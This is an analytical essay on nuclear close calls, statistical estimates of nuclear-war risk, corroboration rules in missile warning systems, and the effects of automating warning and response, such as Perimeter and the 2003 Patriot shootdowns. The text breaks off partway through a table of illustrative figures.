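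According to Baum and colleagues, the French analyst Bruno Tertrais argues in *"On The Brink"—Really?* (2017) that no incident since the Second World War has come close to nuclear war. Gavin makes a slightly less sweeping claim in *How Dangerous?* (2020), that there has arguably been no real threat of thermonuclear war since the Cuban crisis.

The evidence on false alarms mostly favours Tertrais. In 1979 and 1980 American officers recognised the errors within minutes, and in 1983 Petrov's warning would have had to pass through several command centres before any launch. The Cuban missile crisis is much harder to dismiss, because an American invasion would have faced Soviet battlefield nuclear weapons that the Joint Chiefs did not know about.

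Baum and colleagues compiled sixty incidents that might have threatened to become nuclear war, perhaps the largest such collection at the time. They did not score how close each one came, because experts disagree too much. They suggest thinking of each state as having an inclination to use nuclear weapons, which rises and falls with events, and a threshold that the inclination must cross before the state uses them. This model makes the disagreement over B-59 clearer but cannot settle it. In some accounts, Savitsky crossed his own threshold and Arkhipov held the submarine back, while in others Savitsky never crossed it.

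Claims of this kind still appear, and politicians who say they prevented a war have an obvious interest in presenting it as close. After the conflict between India and Pakistan in May 2025, President Trump said that the United States had stopped what could have been "a bad nuclear war". Perkovich (2026) cites studies by Indian and Pakistani analysts, who concluded that neither side had made a nuclear threat or thought the other had made one.

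### What Pelopidas means by luck

Benoît Pelopidas, who co-wrote the Chatham House report, has tried hardest to make luck a subject for research rather than a figure of speech. In *Power, luck, and scholarly responsibility at the end of the world(s)*, Pelopidas (2020) offers what he calls the first distinctive definition of nuclear luck. Roughly, a good outcome is lucky to the extent that nobody's control over the weapons can explain it. An officer who catches a false alarm by following a procedure designed for that purpose is therefore not an example of luck. An example from October 1962 is that American fighters armed with nuclear missiles happened not to meet the Soviet fighters sent after a stray U-2.

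Pelopidas (2017), in *The unbearable lightness of luck*, argues that overconfidence in control is dangerous. Hindsight encourages it because a crisis that ended peacefully looks as if somebody was managing it, and secrecy adds to it by hiding the moments when nobody was in control. Kalanyos notes that McNamara argued against the role of luck in the Cuban crisis until late in life, and his change of mind fits Pelopidas's argument. By then, the public had learned of Soviet battlefield weapons in Cuba and the nuclear torpedo on B-59.

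According to Weiner (2023), most accounts of nuclear accidents and misunderstandings suggest that deterrence "fails safe", meaning that cool heads prevail and leaders choose not to launch. This view, which Pelopidas opposes, makes each incident seem a tolerable exception, but the incidents are warnings if the good outcomes were coincidences.

Writers disagree about how far luck differs from ordinary probability. Kalanyos defines luck as what slips through the gaps in risk management, and criticises an earlier writer, Alan Phillips, for trying to calculate it. The criticism goes too far. Any precise figure is open to doubt, but someone who says that luck kept the peace is claiming that there was a substantial chance of war, which is a claim about probability, however rough.

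Luck and safeguards are also compatible explanations. The invented checks in the opening section let through one false alarm in eight during a crisis. They would deserve most of the credit for stopping any single alarm, but they would stop ten such alarms in a row only about 26 per cent of the time (0.875¹⁰), so getting through all ten would also take some luck.

Katzenstein (2025), in *The Missiles of 1962*, gives luck an even larger role, attributing the many close calls to Machiavelli's *fortuna*. He thinks base commanders and submarine captains were crucial in stopping escalation during the Cuban crisis. The evidence from the submarine B-59 does not quite support this, since its captain was the man who needed calming. Katzenstein is more convincing on the leaders, arguing that Kennedy and Khrushchev came to see accidental war as a common enemy as uncertainty overwhelmed their calculations.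 If so, a frightening experience of luck can produce caution. Kalanyos proposes a more general hypothesis that leaders who feel they have been lucky become less confident and more willing to cooperate.

### What 77 years can show

The Soviet Union tested its first nuclear weapon in 1949, which ended the American monopoly. In the 77 years since, no state has attacked another with nuclear weapons. If every year carried the same independent risk of nuclear war, *p*, the chance of 77 years without one would be (1 − *p*)⁷⁷.

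| Constant annual risk | Chance of no nuclear war in 77 years | Chance of at least one in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | 10% |
| 0.35% | 76% | 30% |
| 1% | 46% | 63% |
| 3.8% | 5% | 98% |
| 10% | 0.03% | Over 99.9% |

Statisticians would call 3.8 per cent a year the 95 per cent upper bound, because at any higher risk the chance of 77 years without nuclear war would have been less than 5 per cent. The record therefore rules out very high risks with some confidence. The engineer Martin Hellman, who estimates the risk only to the nearest power of ten, considers 10 per cent a year almost surely too high.

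The record is much less informative about lower risks. It is only about twice as likely if the annual risk is 0.1 per cent as if it is 1 per cent, yet the chance of nuclear war over the next century would be 10 per cent at the lower risk and 63 per cent at the higher. The figure of 0.35 per cent comes from the forecaster Nate Silver. Katzenstein, who thinks it not unreasonable, says it implies at least one nuclear war in the next 200 years and, if such a war killed a billion people, about 5 million expected deaths a year. An annual risk of 0.35 per cent gives roughly even odds of a war in that time and 3.5 million expected deaths a year.

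A human lifetime without an accident is too short to prove that nuclear weapons meet the safety standards their owners have set. According to Lewis and colleagues, the US Army said in a 1955 report that a 1 in 100,000 annual chance of a hydrogen bomb exploding accidentally in the United States was acceptable. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the annual risk was below that level would take about 300,000 years without such an accident, if the clean record were the only evidence.

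Counting close calls instead of years does not help much. With ten independent and equally dangerous close calls, a clean record would be consistent with up to a 26 per cent chance of war in each. With the sixty incidents listed by Baum and colleagues, the bound falls to about 5 per cent, but only because the same clean record is spread over more events. A longer list does not lower the risk per year. The calculation also gives a six-second computer error the same weight as the Cuban crisis, so little can be concluded from either number.

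Scouras, in *Reflections*, objects to calculations that extend a constant risk far into the future, because weapons, governments and relations between states change too fast. If the annual risk started at 1 per cent and halved every twenty years, the chance of nuclear war ever occurring would be about 25 per cent, instead of rising towards certainty. This answers the claim that deterrence must eventually fail, which Kalanyos attributes to the scholar Matthew Rendall, but only if the risk keeps falling. New nuclear states or the end of arms-control agreements could raise it.

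Engineers can estimate the risk of a reactor accident by working through the possible failures, but Scouras points out that this method is much less developed for people who adapt to one another's choices. Experts' estimates of the risk of nuclear war are no substitute, because experts tend to understate their own uncertainty. Scouras thinks a careful study might find only that the probability of nuclear war could be high or low, which would still be useful for answering anyone who is certain it is low.

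### Missing cases and missing observers

The known close calls are not a representative sample. Lewis and colleagues warn that the thirteen they list may be only a small part of the total. Their list includes none from China or North Korea, about which little is public. Declassification alone does not fix this, because researchers still have to find an incident in the papers and recognise it. Bennett adds that some of the people who nearly caused an accident may never have known they did.

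The true risk could be higher or lower than the record suggests, depending on what the missing incidents were like. If there were ninety unknown close calls besides the known ten, and none led to war, the upper bound on the danger of each would fall from 26 per cent to 3 per cent. The safeguards would also look better, having stopped a hundred alarms instead of ten. But if the unknown cases included a few in which only an accident of timing prevented a launch, the record would look much worse. To judge the risk, researchers need to know how each incident ended as well as how many there were.

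Storytelling creates another bias, because journalists can more easily make a hero of one officer who dismisses an alarm against his instruments than of four command posts that follow a procedure and dismiss it together. Almost nobody remembers the thousands of routine conferences that American duty officers held in 1979 and 1980. Petrov became famous, but few people can name the officers above him who would have had to believe the alarm. Readers who know only the famous cases will overestimate how often a single person kept an alarm from leading to war.

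A more philosophical argument is that survival is no evidence of safety, because nobody would be left to study a record of extinction. Philosophers call this blind spot an "anthropic shadow". Pelopidas makes a related charge of "survivability bias" against nuclear scholarship.

Critics of the anthropic shadow describe a prisoner who faces a firing squad and finds that every marksman has missed. He could not have observed his own death, but he would still be right to suspect that they missed on purpose. Similarly, people who are alive after 77 years have some reason to prefer theories on which survival was likely.

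The shadow is also faint for most nuclear wars, because they would leave survivors. Scouras notes that some nuclear wars might kill 10,000 people or fewer and others a billion or more. Suppose the annual risk was 1 per cent, giving a 46 per cent chance of a clean record, and a war would have killed a billion of the world's 8 billion people. If possible histories are weighted by the number of people left to look back on them, the chance of seeing a clean record rises only to about 49 per cent. The effect becomes large only for wars that would kill nearly everyone.

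### The main episodes compared

The four questions of the opening section separate the episodes better than a general verdict of luck or safety does.

| Episode | Was the danger or order real? | Could this person stop the next step? | Who else stood in the way? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nicholas II cancels mobilisation, 1914 | Yes | Yes, for less than a day | Germany's leaders, who may already have chosen war | Records of the time, which Van Evera and Trachtenberg read differently |
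| Kennedy holds back a strike after the loss of a U-2, 1962 | Yes | Yes | Nobody on the American side | White House records of the time |
| Arkhipov calms Savitsky on B-59, 1962 | No, the explosions were signals | By persuasion; a formal veto is doubtful | Savitsky himself, the weapons officer and the crew | Orlov and other crew members, decades later |
| Bassett questions an order on Okinawa, 1962 | Unproven | Yes, if it happened | The major who sent the order | Bordne alone, whom other airmen dispute |
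| American duty officers reject warnings, 1979 and 1980 | No | They could discredit the warning | Other command posts, senior officers and Carter | Brown's reports; Hart and Goldwater's inquiry |
| Petrov reports a malfunction, 1983 | No | He could only advise | Several command centres and the leadership | Petrov's interviews; Podvig's reconstruction |
| Minter leaves his aircraft off alert, 1983 | The Soviet alert was real, but probably not an attack | Yes, on Perroots's advice | Soviet commanders and both governments | Perroots's memorandum of 1989 |
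| Rogers fires on Flight 655, 1988 | No | Yes, but he did not | A superior with no time to check | Fogarty's inquiry and the ship's tapes |
| Russian officers assess a Norwegian rocket, 1995 | The rocket was real, the attack was not | Probably, by discrediting the warning | The General Staff and Yeltsin | Conflicting accounts, which Podvig assesses |
| Jackson refuses to block a runway, 1999 | Yes | He could delay it | Dannatt, London and Washington | Clark's and Jackson's own accounts |

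Lack of confirmation is the most common brake. It was the main one in 1979 and 1980, and it contributed to Petrov's doubts, Minter's restraint and probably the Russian assessment in 1995. These people differed in rank, nationality and temperament, which suggests that many others in their places would also have waited. Rogers is the important exception, because he held his fire once for lack of confirmation and then fired without it.

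Leaders were also cautious in several crises. Kennedy and Khrushchev drew back in 1962, and Reagan ordered no military response to the loss of the Korean airliner in 1983. Nicholas was cautious too, but his army had no plan that let him wait.

Other brakes depended much more on who happened to be present. Arkhipov was aboard B-59 because he was the brigade's chief of staff, and he was not on the other three submarines. Petrov was covering for a sick colleague, although a less sceptical officer in his place would probably have made little difference. Jackson's case was mixed, because another general might have been less stubborn, but any British general could have telephoned London. Savitsky could not contact Moscow, so Arkhipov's character mattered a great deal.

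## Corroboration rules in warning systems since 1980

The duty officers of 1979 and 1980 doubted the attacks on their screens because the satellites and radars had detected nothing. In procedures issued on 12 and 27 June 1980, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff made this reasoning a rule. They told commanders not to move their forces or raise their readiness because of computer-generated threat data unless direct data from a sensor confirmed the threat. Under such a rule, even an officer who believes the warning has to wait for confirmation, so restraint doesn't depend on having a sceptical officer on duty.

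*3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980), a military talking paper of 13 June, shows how the rule applied to bombers. Strategic Air Command would take no precautionary steps until NORAD expressed medium or high confidence in an attack, or until direct data from the infrared satellites or the Pave Paws coastal radars showed missiles. The rule would have kept bomber crews from starting their engines on 3 June, because the command already had direct data showing no missiles.

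However, one sensor was enough to satisfy the rule. The rule protected against a fault between the sensors and the screens, but not against a fault in a sensor or its ground station. In the two March 1980 incidents that the Joint Chiefs of Staff reported, test data entered the warning system first through a radar's computer and the next day through a satellite ground station. In either case, the test data could have passed for direct sensor data.

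### Repairing the computers

After the error of 3 June, engineers installed a program to recognise it if it recurred. According to the Department of Defense report to President Carter, the program failed to catch the error when it came back three days later, and bomber crews started their engines again. NORAD then switched to a backup computer with completely different hardware and software, although the backup lacked some of the displays that officers used to assess an attack in detail.

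The command centres also kept a secure telephone line open, under an arrangement called Voice Tell. According to Brzezinski's fact sheet, officers could use the line to override a false computer warning. The 2011 instruction that Hayes analysed still lists Voice Tell as a way to pass on warnings if the data lines or the main computers fail.

In May 1981 the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reviewed the repairs. The table is based on its report, *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981).

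| Weakness | Repair |
|---|---|
| Engineers tested software on the live warning system | A separate test centre in Colorado Springs, which cost $16 million |
| Messages for testing the lines had the format of a real attack warning | Ordinary communications test messages |
| NORAD could not see what it was sending to other command posts | A display of outgoing messages, with NORAD's commander releasing every warning |
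| Nothing checked that a warning matched the data behind it | Programs that trace each message from input to transmission |

GAO considered the failures of November 1979 and June 1980 preventable. It thought officers might again misread a real launch, as in March 1980, because "no system can be built to cover all exceptions". The system had 84 computers and more than ten million software instructions, but too little capacity, so NORAD had postponed 49 missile-warning requirements. GAO blamed divided management and an order to use standard military computers that did not suit the job. NORAD did not expect to finish replacing the computers until 1988.

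In 1985 GAO reported that false alarms were still occurring after the repairs, and that computers at NORAD and other command posts did not process data identically. This could confuse commanders during a real attack if two posts saw different numbers of missiles. Making every computer identical would have prevented that confusion, but it would also have removed a way to detect false alarms. In June 1980, disagreement between the screens had helped officers recognise the false attack.

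### Two kinds of sensor

A stronger check is dual phenomenology, confirming an attack with two types of sensor that rely on different physics. An infrared satellite detects the heat of a missile's engine, while a radar detects radio waves reflected from the missile. Sunlight on high clouds can look like engine heat, as it did in the Petrov incident, but it produces no radar echo. The moon returned an echo to the Thule radar in 1960, but an infrared satellite would not have registered it as a launch. Hart and Goldwater wrote in 1980 that dual phenomenology had been "a fundamental and critical design feature" of American warning for many years.

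Satellites and radars cannot confirm each other immediately. A satellite detects an intercontinental missile within about a minute of launch, but a radar cannot detect it until it climbs above the radar's horizon. The Space Review, an online magazine, gives warning times of about 15 minutes for the American long-range radars and up to 27 minutes for satellites. If the flight takes 30 minutes, a usable satellite warning comes about 3 minutes after launch and a radar warning about 15 minutes after. During the 12 minutes in between, officers have only the satellite's evidence, and the lack of a radar detection does not show that the warning is false, as in Petrov's case.

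Hart and Goldwater describe dual phenomenology as a cross-check for ambiguous data. *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (Richter and Tom, 2026) describes it as a requirement that two sources confirm an attack before the United States retaliates. The first description fits the American launch procedure better, because no officer can overrule a president who orders a launch on a satellite report alone. The check works earlier, by limiting how much confidence officers express when they brief the president.

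Some officials thought even this was too little to justify a launch. In autumn 1979 Odom argued against firing Minuteman missiles on electronic warning. The National Security Archive quotes his view that the technology was "just not good enough" to show whether an attack on the missiles had begun. He added that the Minutemen would hit empty Soviet silos.

Sensor coverage also has gaps. Under the 2011 instruction, operators rate each type of sensor green if it covers at least 75 per cent of the area from which an attack might come, yellow for 25 to 75 per cent, and red below that. Up to a quarter of the area can therefore lack one of the two types of sensor even when that type is rated green.

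### What a second alarm is worth

A calculation with illustrative figures shows why independence matters. Suppose that on an ordinary night the probability of a nuclear attack is one in a million. A sensor detects a real attack with probability 0.99 and gives a false alarm on one night in a thousand. If it reports an attack, the probability that the attack is real is

0.99 × 0.000001 ÷ (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.001 × 0.999999) ≈ 0.001

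or 0.1 per cent. A highly accurate sensor can therefore be wrong 999 times out of 1,000 when it reports an attack, because real attacks are so much rarer than its mistakes.

If a sensor has a 0.99 probability of sounding an alarm during an attack and a 0.001 probability of sounding one when there is no attack, its alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by 990. Starting from odds of one in a million, one alarm raises them to about one in a thousand, and a second, independent alarm raises them to about even. But if the second sensor repeats the first one's mistakes half the time, its alarm only about doubles the odds.

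| Evidence | Ordinary night (prior of one in a million) | Crisis (prior of one in a thousand) |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor reports an attack | 0.1% | 50% |
| Two independent sensors report it | 50% | 99.9% |
| Two sensors report it, but the second repeats half of the first one's errors | 0.2% | 66% |
| One sensor reports it, and an independent one that should see it does not | 0.001% | 1% |

Two independent sensors would both give a false alarm on the same night about once in 2,700 years. If they shared half their errors, this would happen about once every five and a half years.

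The last row shows that in a crisis, one alarm makes an attack as likely as not, but the chance falls to 1 per cent if a second working sensor detects nothing. A rule that makes officers wait for the second sensor is most useful in a crisis, when they are most tempted not to wait.

The actual false-alarm rate depends on what counts as an alarm. Hart and Goldwater counted 147 conferences about possible threats, or about one every four days. NORAD officials told them that faulty computers or communications equipment also produced a false indication two or three times a year, though nobody had kept records before June. The four threat assessment conferences amount to about seven per thousand nights. With the same prior of one in a million, an alarm that reached that level would have had roughly a one in 7,400 chance of being real.

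The two columns differ only in the prior, which is somebody's judgement of how likely war was before the alarm and can't be measured by a sensor. An officer who starts out thinking war is a thousand times more likely than his colleague does will find one alarm as convincing as his colleague finds two.

### When two reports are really one

Warning systems send the same report by several routes in case one fails. The 2011 instruction describes messages that travel over a fast line and again over a slower one built to survive an attack. The receiving computer has to delete the second copy, or one missile might look like two. A station can also report one missile under two different track numbers, and must then cancel one of them. In both cases an officer could mistake the duplicate for confirmation of the first report.

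Two American satellites watching from different angles, which Hayes calls "stereo" coverage, locate a missile better than one satellite can. But both detect heat, so they do not provide dual phenomenology, and a heat source that triggers a false alarm in one may also trigger one in the other.

Software can also combine evidence so thoroughly that nobody can separate it. China now has large warning radars and infrared satellites, so it could require the two to agree, but Richter and Tom think it probably does not. Chinese military researchers have worked on merging data from many sensors into one assessment, which is faster and less vulnerable to noise in any single sensor. But an officer who receives only one confident assessment may be unable to tell whether radar and infrared each detected a missile or one strong signal outweighed a weak one.

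Richter and Tom's evidence is indirect, since it comes mostly from technical journals and doctrine, and they admit that nobody outside China can be highly confident about its rules. Chinese writers know about the danger, and a 2021 article in the Chinese army's newspaper used the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 to argue against automatic retaliation. Richter and Tom would be more reassured if the result from the merged sensor data were only advisory, or if separate programs assessed the data from each kind of sensor.

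### Blinded sensors and short flights

An enemy who knows that two sensors must agree could try to disable one of them. Postol (2022) describes how nuclear explosions high above the atmosphere could blind Russian warning radars. X-rays from the explosions would strip electrons from the air at altitudes of 60 to 80 kilometres, creating a layer that would absorb the radars' signals. Even an undamaged radar might detect nothing behind that layer.

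Planners who require confirmation from two types of sensor also have to decide what to do when a radar stops working. If they still insist on two confirmations, an attacker can prevent a timely reply by disabling one type of sensor. If they accept one sensor while the other is out of action, a false alarm during a breakdown becomes more dangerous. If they treat the loss of a radar as a sign of attack, a fire or a power cut could set off the alarm.

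In May 2024 Ukrainian drones damaged a Russian early-warning radar at Armavir, in southern Russia. The attack was part of a conventional war, but a Russian officer would also expect damage to a warning radar before a nuclear strike. Satellites could show whether missiles were following. Russia has been launching replacements for its Oko satellites since 2015, but outsiders have to infer from the replacements' orbits how many still work. This makes it hard for them to judge how much a damaged radar weakens Russia's ability to check an alarm.

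The United States has made its satellite warning harder to interrupt. Its SBIRS infrared satellites, which are replacing an older series, can scan a wide area while watching one place continuously, according to CSIS, an American research institute. Hayes notes that in April 2025 the Space Force announced the acceptance of a new mobile ground system for them, and that observers have been following the construction of antennas on Guam since late 2024. These additions make the satellite data more likely to arrive, but they don't provide a second kind of evidence. Hayes also doubts that a system designed for ballistic missiles can give early warning of newer cruise missiles and drones. Cruise missiles and bombers give off much less heat than a rocket, so satellites may not confirm what radar detects.

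Missiles with short flight times leave less time to check a warning. For missiles aimed at American forces abroad, the 2011 instruction adopts a policy of "assured warning", which favors the fastest possible report over an unambiguous one and accepts more false alarms. This makes sense for troops who need to reach a shelter, because a needless run does them little harm. But the same satellites and some of the same ground stations also serve strategic warning, so a fault in them could affect both kinds of warning.

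### The missile that landed in Pakistan

On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile, almost certainly a BrahMos, into Pakistan. It carried no warhead and killed nobody. Sensors could confirm that a missile was coming, but not whether India meant to attack.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Flying Under The Radar* reports the Pakistani air force's timetable. Pakistani radar picked up the missile at 18:43:43, when it was over India. It crossed the border three minutes later and crashed near the town of Mian Channu at 18:50:29, after less than four minutes in Pakistani airspace. A rule that required twelve more minutes of evidence would have been useless, because the missile crashed less than seven minutes after radar detected it.

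Pakistan may also have tracked the missile badly. Its officers placed the first detection near Sirsa and thought the missile had been heading for an Indian firing range before it turned. Indian officials said they had launched it near Ambala, about 175 kilometres from Sirsa, and that it followed the route it would have taken in a war. The Federation of American Scientists finds the Indian account of the launch site more likely because India has a known BrahMos base near Ambala.

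India could have settled the question of intent by calling Pakistan on one of their military hotlines, but Pakistani officials said that it did not. India confirmed the accident only after 48 hours. Kimball (2022), in *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan*, contrasts this delay with a 2005 agreement under which each country gives at least 72 hours' notice of ballistic missile tests. That agreement would not have covered this launch, since BrahMos is a cruise missile and India could not have given notice of an accidental launch.

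Pakistan grounded military and civil aircraft for nearly six hours and reportedly put strike aircraft on high alert. Bloomberg News' *Errant Indian Missile Nearly Led to Pakistan Retaliatory Strike* (2022) cites unnamed sources who said that Pakistan prepared to fire a similar missile at India but held back because a first assessment suggested that something was amiss. If they were right, doubt stopped a retaliatory strike, but the article does not explain who had the doubt or why. Pakistani officers said publicly that they had not tried to shoot down the Indian missile because their peacetime measures differed from those for a crisis.

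India first blamed the firing of a BrahMos missile into Pakistan on a technical malfunction, then on human error. Kadidal (2022) reported that the Indian Air Force dismissed three officers after finding that they had departed from standard procedures. Ul Hassan (2024), in *Real motives behind BrahMos firing into Pakistan*, quotes a later court filing in which the air force said that the missile's combat connectors had stayed plugged into a junction box while the missile was travelling in a convoy. The Federation of American Scientists pointed out in 2022 that India had a financial reason to prefer human error as the explanation, because it had just sold BrahMos missiles to the Philippines for about $375 million.

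Kazmi, writing for a Pakistani think tank, rules out an accident and considers a deliberate launch most likely. This is hard to believe, because the single missile was unarmed and hit nothing of military value, and India dismissed its own officers over the launch. But if an analyst can still believe it after years of inquiries, an officer with less than seven minutes could easily have believed it too.

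The timing probably mattered more than any procedure. USIP, an American institute that studies conflict, observes that the accident happened during a ceasefire and could have been catastrophic during the India–Pakistan crisis of 2019. The Independent reported that India's government later told a court the misfire could have led to a "situation of war", but the government was defending the dismissals and so had a reason to stress the danger.

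### Which doubts can become rules

People have dismissed warnings for many reasons, and planners can write some of them down more easily than others.

| Reason for doubt | Possible rule | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The attack is too small to make sense | Treat a handful of missiles as doubtful | A large false attack would pass, and a real one might open with a single missile |
| Another sensor sees nothing | Wait for direct data from it | Its silence means nothing until the missile should be in view |
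| A sensor is faulty or new | Report its condition and give it less weight | Damage may be the first sign of an attack |
| The numbers jump about, or command posts see different attacks | Compare every message with the data behind it | Damaged communications could make a real attack look just as odd |
| The rival has no reason to attack now | Demand more evidence in peacetime | Somebody has to decide when peacetime has ended |
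| The launch may be an accident | Ask the other government | It may not answer, or may not be believed |

Sensor health is a better candidate for coding than attack size. A computer can count missiles, but the attack-size rule that helped Petrov would have given the wrong answer on 3 June 1980, when Strategic Air Command's screen showed 2,020 missiles. American operators already have to report any regional warning outage that they expect to last more than two minutes, and a computer can give less weight to a sensor that is working badly.

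Political context is much harder to write into a corroboration rule. Planners could use the official alert level as a rough measure of tension and require stronger evidence when it is low. But the alert level might lag behind events or rise because of the false alarm itself. An officer may also know that the rival's army is on holiday or that its leader has just offered a concession. No list could anticipate every such fact, and the same fact can support opposite conclusions, since a holiday is also a good time for a surprise attack.

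Hart and Goldwater thought checklists were essential under the pressure of a real attack, but doubted that anyone could write one for every situation. They asked whether training gave officers the right balance between following the list and using their judgement. They also recommended that the command that decides whether an attack is under way should stay separate from the one that would respond. Nobody they questioned disagreed, although the idea had received little formal study. An officer responsible for getting bombers off the ground has a strong reason to believe a warning early, so it helps if someone else has to decide whether it is true.

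## What automation would remove and what it would correct

Software can apply a corroboration rule faster than an officer can, and it does not get tired or frightened. The Soviet Union considered letting machines answer an attack as well as detect one. In the 1970s its engineers began work on Perimeter, a system meant to guarantee retaliation even if an American strike killed the country's leaders.

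### Perimeter and its duty officers

Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, gave an early public account of Perimeter, a Soviet system that he said could launch thousands of warheads automatically once the top commanders were dead or out of action. On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked two Soviet long-range missiles launched forty minutes apart. Blair wrote that the launches, which looked like an ordinary test, were an exercise of Perimeter. The first missile probably broadcast a launch order in flight that triggered the second.

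In other accounts, people remained in the launch chain. Yarynich, the retired colonel on whom Podvig relied, visited Perimeter's bunkers in the early 1980s. A column about him in West Hawaii Today (2012) describes deeply buried concrete spheres where a handful of duty officers might have had to decide whether to retaliate. Some writers still claim that seismic and radiation sensors let Perimeter launch by itself, while others report that its designers considered and rejected this. Yarynich's version deserves more weight because he had been inside the bunkers. The disagreement may also be partly about the meaning of "automatic", because after the officers acted, the order could have reached the missiles without anyone else's help.

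If Perimeter was the reserve system described in Podvig's 2001 book, its officers could have ordered a launch only after losing contact with the leadership and detecting nuclear explosions. They would have known little about events outside beyond their instrument readings, and they might have felt they had nothing left to lose. But they could still have waited or refused, and full automation would have removed both possibilities.

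### What an officer supplies

Officers in the chain of command slow a decision because they have to read reports and telephone someone about them. They also bring knowledge that the sensors do not provide, such as Petrov's experience of Oko's faults, and they can refuse to act. Their fear of the consequences can prevent an attack or cause one. Captain Shumkov did not want to fire a torpedo that would destroy his own submarine, but the Iranian operator who shot down Flight 752 fired because he was afraid to wait.

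How much human hesitation and friction remains depends on what the software does. It may only assess whether an attack is under way, also recommend a response, or respond by itself.

| What an officer supplies | Software assesses | Software recommends | Software responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Survives, and may grow if the assessment is quicker | Weakens, because a recommendation creates pressure to act | Vanishes, unless programmers build in a wait |
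| Outside knowledge | Weakens if officers see only the verdict | Weakens further, because they must argue against a finished plan | Vanishes, apart from what programmers foresaw |
| Fear of the consequences | Survives | Weakens, because an officer can blame the recommendation | Vanishes, and so does panic |
| Power to refuse | Survives | Survives on paper but weakens in practice | Passes to whoever decides to switch the system on |

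### The Patriot losses of 2003

Patriot, an American air-defence system, has two modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system designed to shoot down warheads at the edge of space in a nuclear war. Patriot works in lower and more crowded skies, where it is much easier to mistake one object for another.

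Hawley, an army psychologist who worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, recalls that when the army introduced it in 1984, the guidance to crews was not to use automatic mode. Crews used that mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991 because there isn't enough time for people to manage each step of intercepting a ballistic missile. Hawley thinks the army was too pleased with the results and began to trust automatic mode too much.

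During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three crew members, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary. The first, on 22 March, was a British Tornado. The Patriot system had classified it as a missile that homes in on radars. The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004) reports that the Patriot crew had about sixty seconds to decide whether to fire. US Central Command blamed a faulty transponder on the Tornado. According to the trade newsletter Aerospace Daily & Defense Report, it found that the Patriot crew had followed the rules and fired in what they believed was self-defence.

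Commanders then added a brake by having batteries keep their launchers on standby while the rest of the system stayed in automatic mode, so that somebody would take a second look before it fired. According to Hawley, this failed when radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile, and the officer directing the battalion ordered the launchers brought to ready. He meant only to prepare, but the batteries under him were in automatic mode, which he either did not know or had forgotten. The first available launcher fired and destroyed a US Navy F-18.

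People were in the loop both times but did not stop either engagement. An army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, since both crews had done what the army trained them to do. The Defense Science Board likewise found that operators had learned to trust the software. It added that a battery could be "very much alone", with poor links to other radars and sometimes to its own headquarters. A crew in that position had little outside information to check against what the screen showed.

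Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft in about 41,000 coalition flights, a very low error rate of roughly one in 20,000. But only nine enemy missiles threatened the areas they were defending, so two of the eleven targets they engaged were friendly. The same problem is worse for nuclear warning systems because real attacks are even rarer.

Automation also did what the army wanted. Patriots engaged all nine missiles, and the Defense Science Board counted eight successes and one probable success. The board recommended giving operators more control but did not propose going back to manual operation.

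### Who defers to a machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) studied it in 9,000 adults across nine countries. Participants decided whether the aircraft in each picture belonged to their own side or an enemy. After five practice rounds they had ten real ones, with seven or ten seconds for each picture. In most rounds an adviser, described as either an algorithm or a human analyst, then suggested an answer, and the participant could switch to it. The advice was randomly right or wrong.

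People who knew least about AI switched their answers after an algorithm's advice about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people with a moderate background in AI and 16 per cent for those with the most. Trust in the machine seems to rise with a little knowledge of AI and fall with more. The advice was often correct, so switching was not always a mistake, and these figures measure reliance on the machine rather than bias.

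For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. On the easier pictures, where a careful look could settle the matter, they estimated that a cadet would follow an algorithm's wrong advice 8 per cent of the time and a member of the public 18 per cent. Cadets also gave more weight to whether the adviser had been extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training helps but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The public answered in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, so the date may explain some of the difference.

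The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, far more often than they accepted wrong advice. This is doubtful evidence that people trust machines too little, because the number of trials is about what one would expect if the count included every easy round with an algorithm's advice, even when the advice agreed with the participant's first answer. If so, many of the people counted as rejecting correct advice had already answered correctly.

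These experiments may understate the danger in a warning centre, because the advice in them was wrong about half the time, while real warning software is right on almost every shift. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people make more of these errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. An officer who has seen a program perform perfectly for ten years has good reason to trust it, and may have lost the habit of checking.

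### Where software would do better

Fear and haste distort what people perceive, and software can correct for this. When the Vincennes shot down Flight 655, the ship's computer had the right altitude while the crew were reporting a dive. Kahn and colleagues also write that the computer had identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the navy's inquiry does not support this, since people, not the computer, labelled the aircraft.

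A program can also wait without feeling rushed. If its programmers tell it to withhold a verdict until radar has had time to detect any incoming missiles, it will do so however tense the situation is. Planners can code some of an officer's other reasons for doubt in the same way. Cutting two minutes from the analysis of satellite data could also help by giving a president two more minutes to think, provided that planners did not use those minutes to launch sooner.

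These advantages are greatest when software assesses a warning and a person decides how to respond. They are a weaker argument for letting software respond.

### A trade-off with invented figures

Suppose that in a decade a country has two serious false alarms and a 1 per cent chance of suffering a real nuclear attack. With people in charge, it responds wrongly to 0.1 per cent of false alarms and fails to answer 20 per cent of real attacks. Automation raises the rate of wrong responses to 1 per cent and cuts the rate of unanswered attacks to 5 per cent.

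| Expected number per decade | People | Automation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful launches | 2 × 0.001 = 0.002 | 2 × 0.01 = 0.02 | +0.018 |
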